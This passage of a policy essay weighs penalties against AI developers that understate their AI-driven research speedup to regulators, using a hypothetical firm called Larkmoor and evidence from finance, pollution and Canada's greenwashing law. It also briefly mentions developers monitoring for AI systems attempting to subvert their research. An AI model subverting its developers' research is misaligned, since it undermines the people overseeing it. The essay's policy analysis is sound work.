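The reputational loss depends on whom the lie hurt, so multiplying Larkmoor's expected fine by 7.5 would be a mistake. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British cases from 2001 to 2011, when regulators announced an investigation only after it ended, together with the penalty. This makes the loss easier to measure than in American cases, where the news leaks out over years. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct harmed customers or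 investors. When it harmed people who did not trade with the company, as money laundering does, the share price did not react.

Pollution cases look similar. The asset manager Mirova summarises a study in which share prices fell by an average of 0.62% after news of environmental violations, less than the legal penalties alone would explain. The reputational loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

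An understated speedup deceives a regulator and puts the public at risk, so it is closer to pollution than to false accounts. When investors learn that a company inflated its profits, they realize it is worth less than they thought. But if they learned that Larkmoor's research was going 2.5 times as fast instead of 1.5, they might decide that the company was worth more. Nobody has studied such a case, but this possibility is a good reason not to rely on the stock market to punish this kind of lie.

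If investors do react, the effect on deterrence is large, because bad publicity requires only detection, not a court victory. If R is the loss from exposure, lying is profitable when B > p × (q × F + R). With a one-in-ten chance of detection and California's $1 million fine, an R of $2 billion would wipe out Larkmoor's gain. If the company were worth $500 billion, that loss would be only 0.4% of its value.

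Unlike the company, the chief executive could go to prison for lying to a federal agency. If she owned 2% of Larkmoor, her share of the $200 million would be $4 million, and even a one-in-200 chance of a prison sentence might outweigh that for her. Karpoff and colleagues note that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware can also be personally liable if the company breaks the law. They argue that counting reputational losses makes the harm to shareholders much larger, though that argument is weaker where the share price doesn't fall.

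A false figure also stays hidden only if everyone who knows the real one keeps quiet. If five people at Larkmoor had seen both numbers, and each had an independent 10% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one would tell would be 41%. With 20 people, it would be 88%. But employees don't decide independently. They watch one another, and Volkswagen's engineers stayed quiet for years. The number of honest people at a company may matter less than whether any of them believes others would speak too.

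Finally, the lie restricts what Larkmoor can say elsewhere. If it tells investors that agents have made its research four times as fast but tells the regulator 1.5 times, anyone who reads both has a reason to investigate. The company then has to defend both numbers, and penalties under securities law, which applies to the one it gave investors, are not capped at $1 million. Unless the two figures measure different things, Larkmoor has to stop boasting to investors, which makes it harder to raise money on its progress. No study seems to have measured how much this deters understatement.

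### Whether heavy fines make honest developers say less

Critics of heavy fines worry mainly that honest companies might respond by reporting vaguely or by not measuring at all. A simple calculation partly supports this concern. Suppose Larkmoor reports honestly, but there is a 50% chance that the regulator disputes the figure and, if it does, a 2% chance that a court wrongly finds against the company. Under a $1 million cap, the expected cost of a wrongful finding is $10,000 per filing. Under a $1.5 billion maximum, it is $15 million, so Larkmoor would have reason to spend a few million dollars on lawyers to make each sentence harder to attack.

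Courts are much less likely to fine an honest company by mistake if the large fine applies only to statements the company knew were false. If courts wrongly found a knowing lie once in a thousand disputes, the expected cost to an honest Larkmoor would be $750,000. A company that lied would still face the full fine if a memo in its files showed that it knew the truth.

The best recent evidence on whether penalties make companies say less comes from Canada. In June 2024, Parliament required companies to substantiate environmental claims about their business using an internationally recognised methodology. Misleading claims could bring fines of C$10 million, three times the benefit or, if the benefit could not be calculated, 3% of worldwide revenue. *Bill C-59* (Sood, 2025), a briefing from a university institute that Canada's largest banks helped to found, reports that by September at least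 34 companies, or 15% of Canada's main share index, had removed environmental disclosures from their websites or added disclaimers. Royal Bank of Canada, one of those banks, dropped a C$500 billion sustainable finance target and blamed the law. National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing* reports that an alliance of the six largest oil sands producers cleared its website of environmental claims days before the law took effect.

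The government eventually agreed with the critics, saying in its budget statement that the rules were "having the opposite of the desired effect", as quoted by the Canadian radio station CKOM. An amendment in March 2026 removed the methodology requirement and part of the private right to bring cases, according to Gowling WLG's *Environmental Claims and Greenwashing*.

The withdrawal of claims is hard to interpret, however. Wren Montgomery of the Greenwash Action Lab argues in Corporate Knights, a business magazine, that many of the companies that went quiet had stopped making claims they could not verify, which would mean the law was working. Canada also combined large fines with an unclear standard, so we can't tell which of the two led the 34 companies to withdraw their claims. The companies could delete those claims because they were voluntary, whereas Larkmoor can't delete a mandatory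 report and so would be more likely to hedge.

The worry about measurement has a basis in theory. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models companies that can choose whether to investigate the dangers of their products. Suppose a test costs $1 million and is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Good news would add $3 million to profits, and published bad news would reduce them by $3 million. A company that may keep bad news to itself expects to gain $1.5 million from testing, which is more than the test costs. A company that has to publish either result expects to gain nothing, so it doesn't test. Compulsory disclosure gives the public more of what companies know, but it also discourages companies from finding out about dangers.

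Polinsky and Shavell's 2006 working paper reports that the same holds if companies are liable for harm only when negligent. If they must pay for harm however careful they were, they are indifferent to revealing the risk, and compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Their model concerns harm from products, not false statements, but a developer protected by a good-faith exception is in a similar position to a company liable only for negligence, because it can't have misreported in bad faith something it never measured.

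*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of their own negligence. It predicts the same with AI and argues that disclosure requirements would help. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) warns that very high sanctions, combined with correspondingly high rewards for whistleblowers, could make AI companies more averse to later regulation. Companies might also use a very generous whistleblower programme as a reason to resist audits, so the paper suggests that introducing such programmes gradually may work better. This is tactical advice rather than a finding about how companies have responded.

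AI developers already measure and publish a good deal, but that doesn't show how they would behave under a penalty. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published automation figures would trigger limits. Publishing the figures therefore carries little risk for either company.

A developer also couldn't stop measuring everything. Of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, it could stop asking researchers how they spend their time or looking for attempts by AI systems to subvert its research, but it would have to keep recording what it spends on computing and salaries, because its accountants need those figures. Larkmoor would also be reluctant to give up its internal speedup estimates if it used them to decide how many chips to buy.

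In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies can avoid bad news because they are free not to test. A law could remove that choice by requiring developers to measure the speedup every quarter by a set method. Treating a missing figure as 2 or more would remove most of the benefit of disobeying. Larkmoor could still do the required measurement carelessly and keep its best analysts on other work. A regulator would have trouble fining a company for that, though it could ask who did the measuring and how many hours they spent on it.
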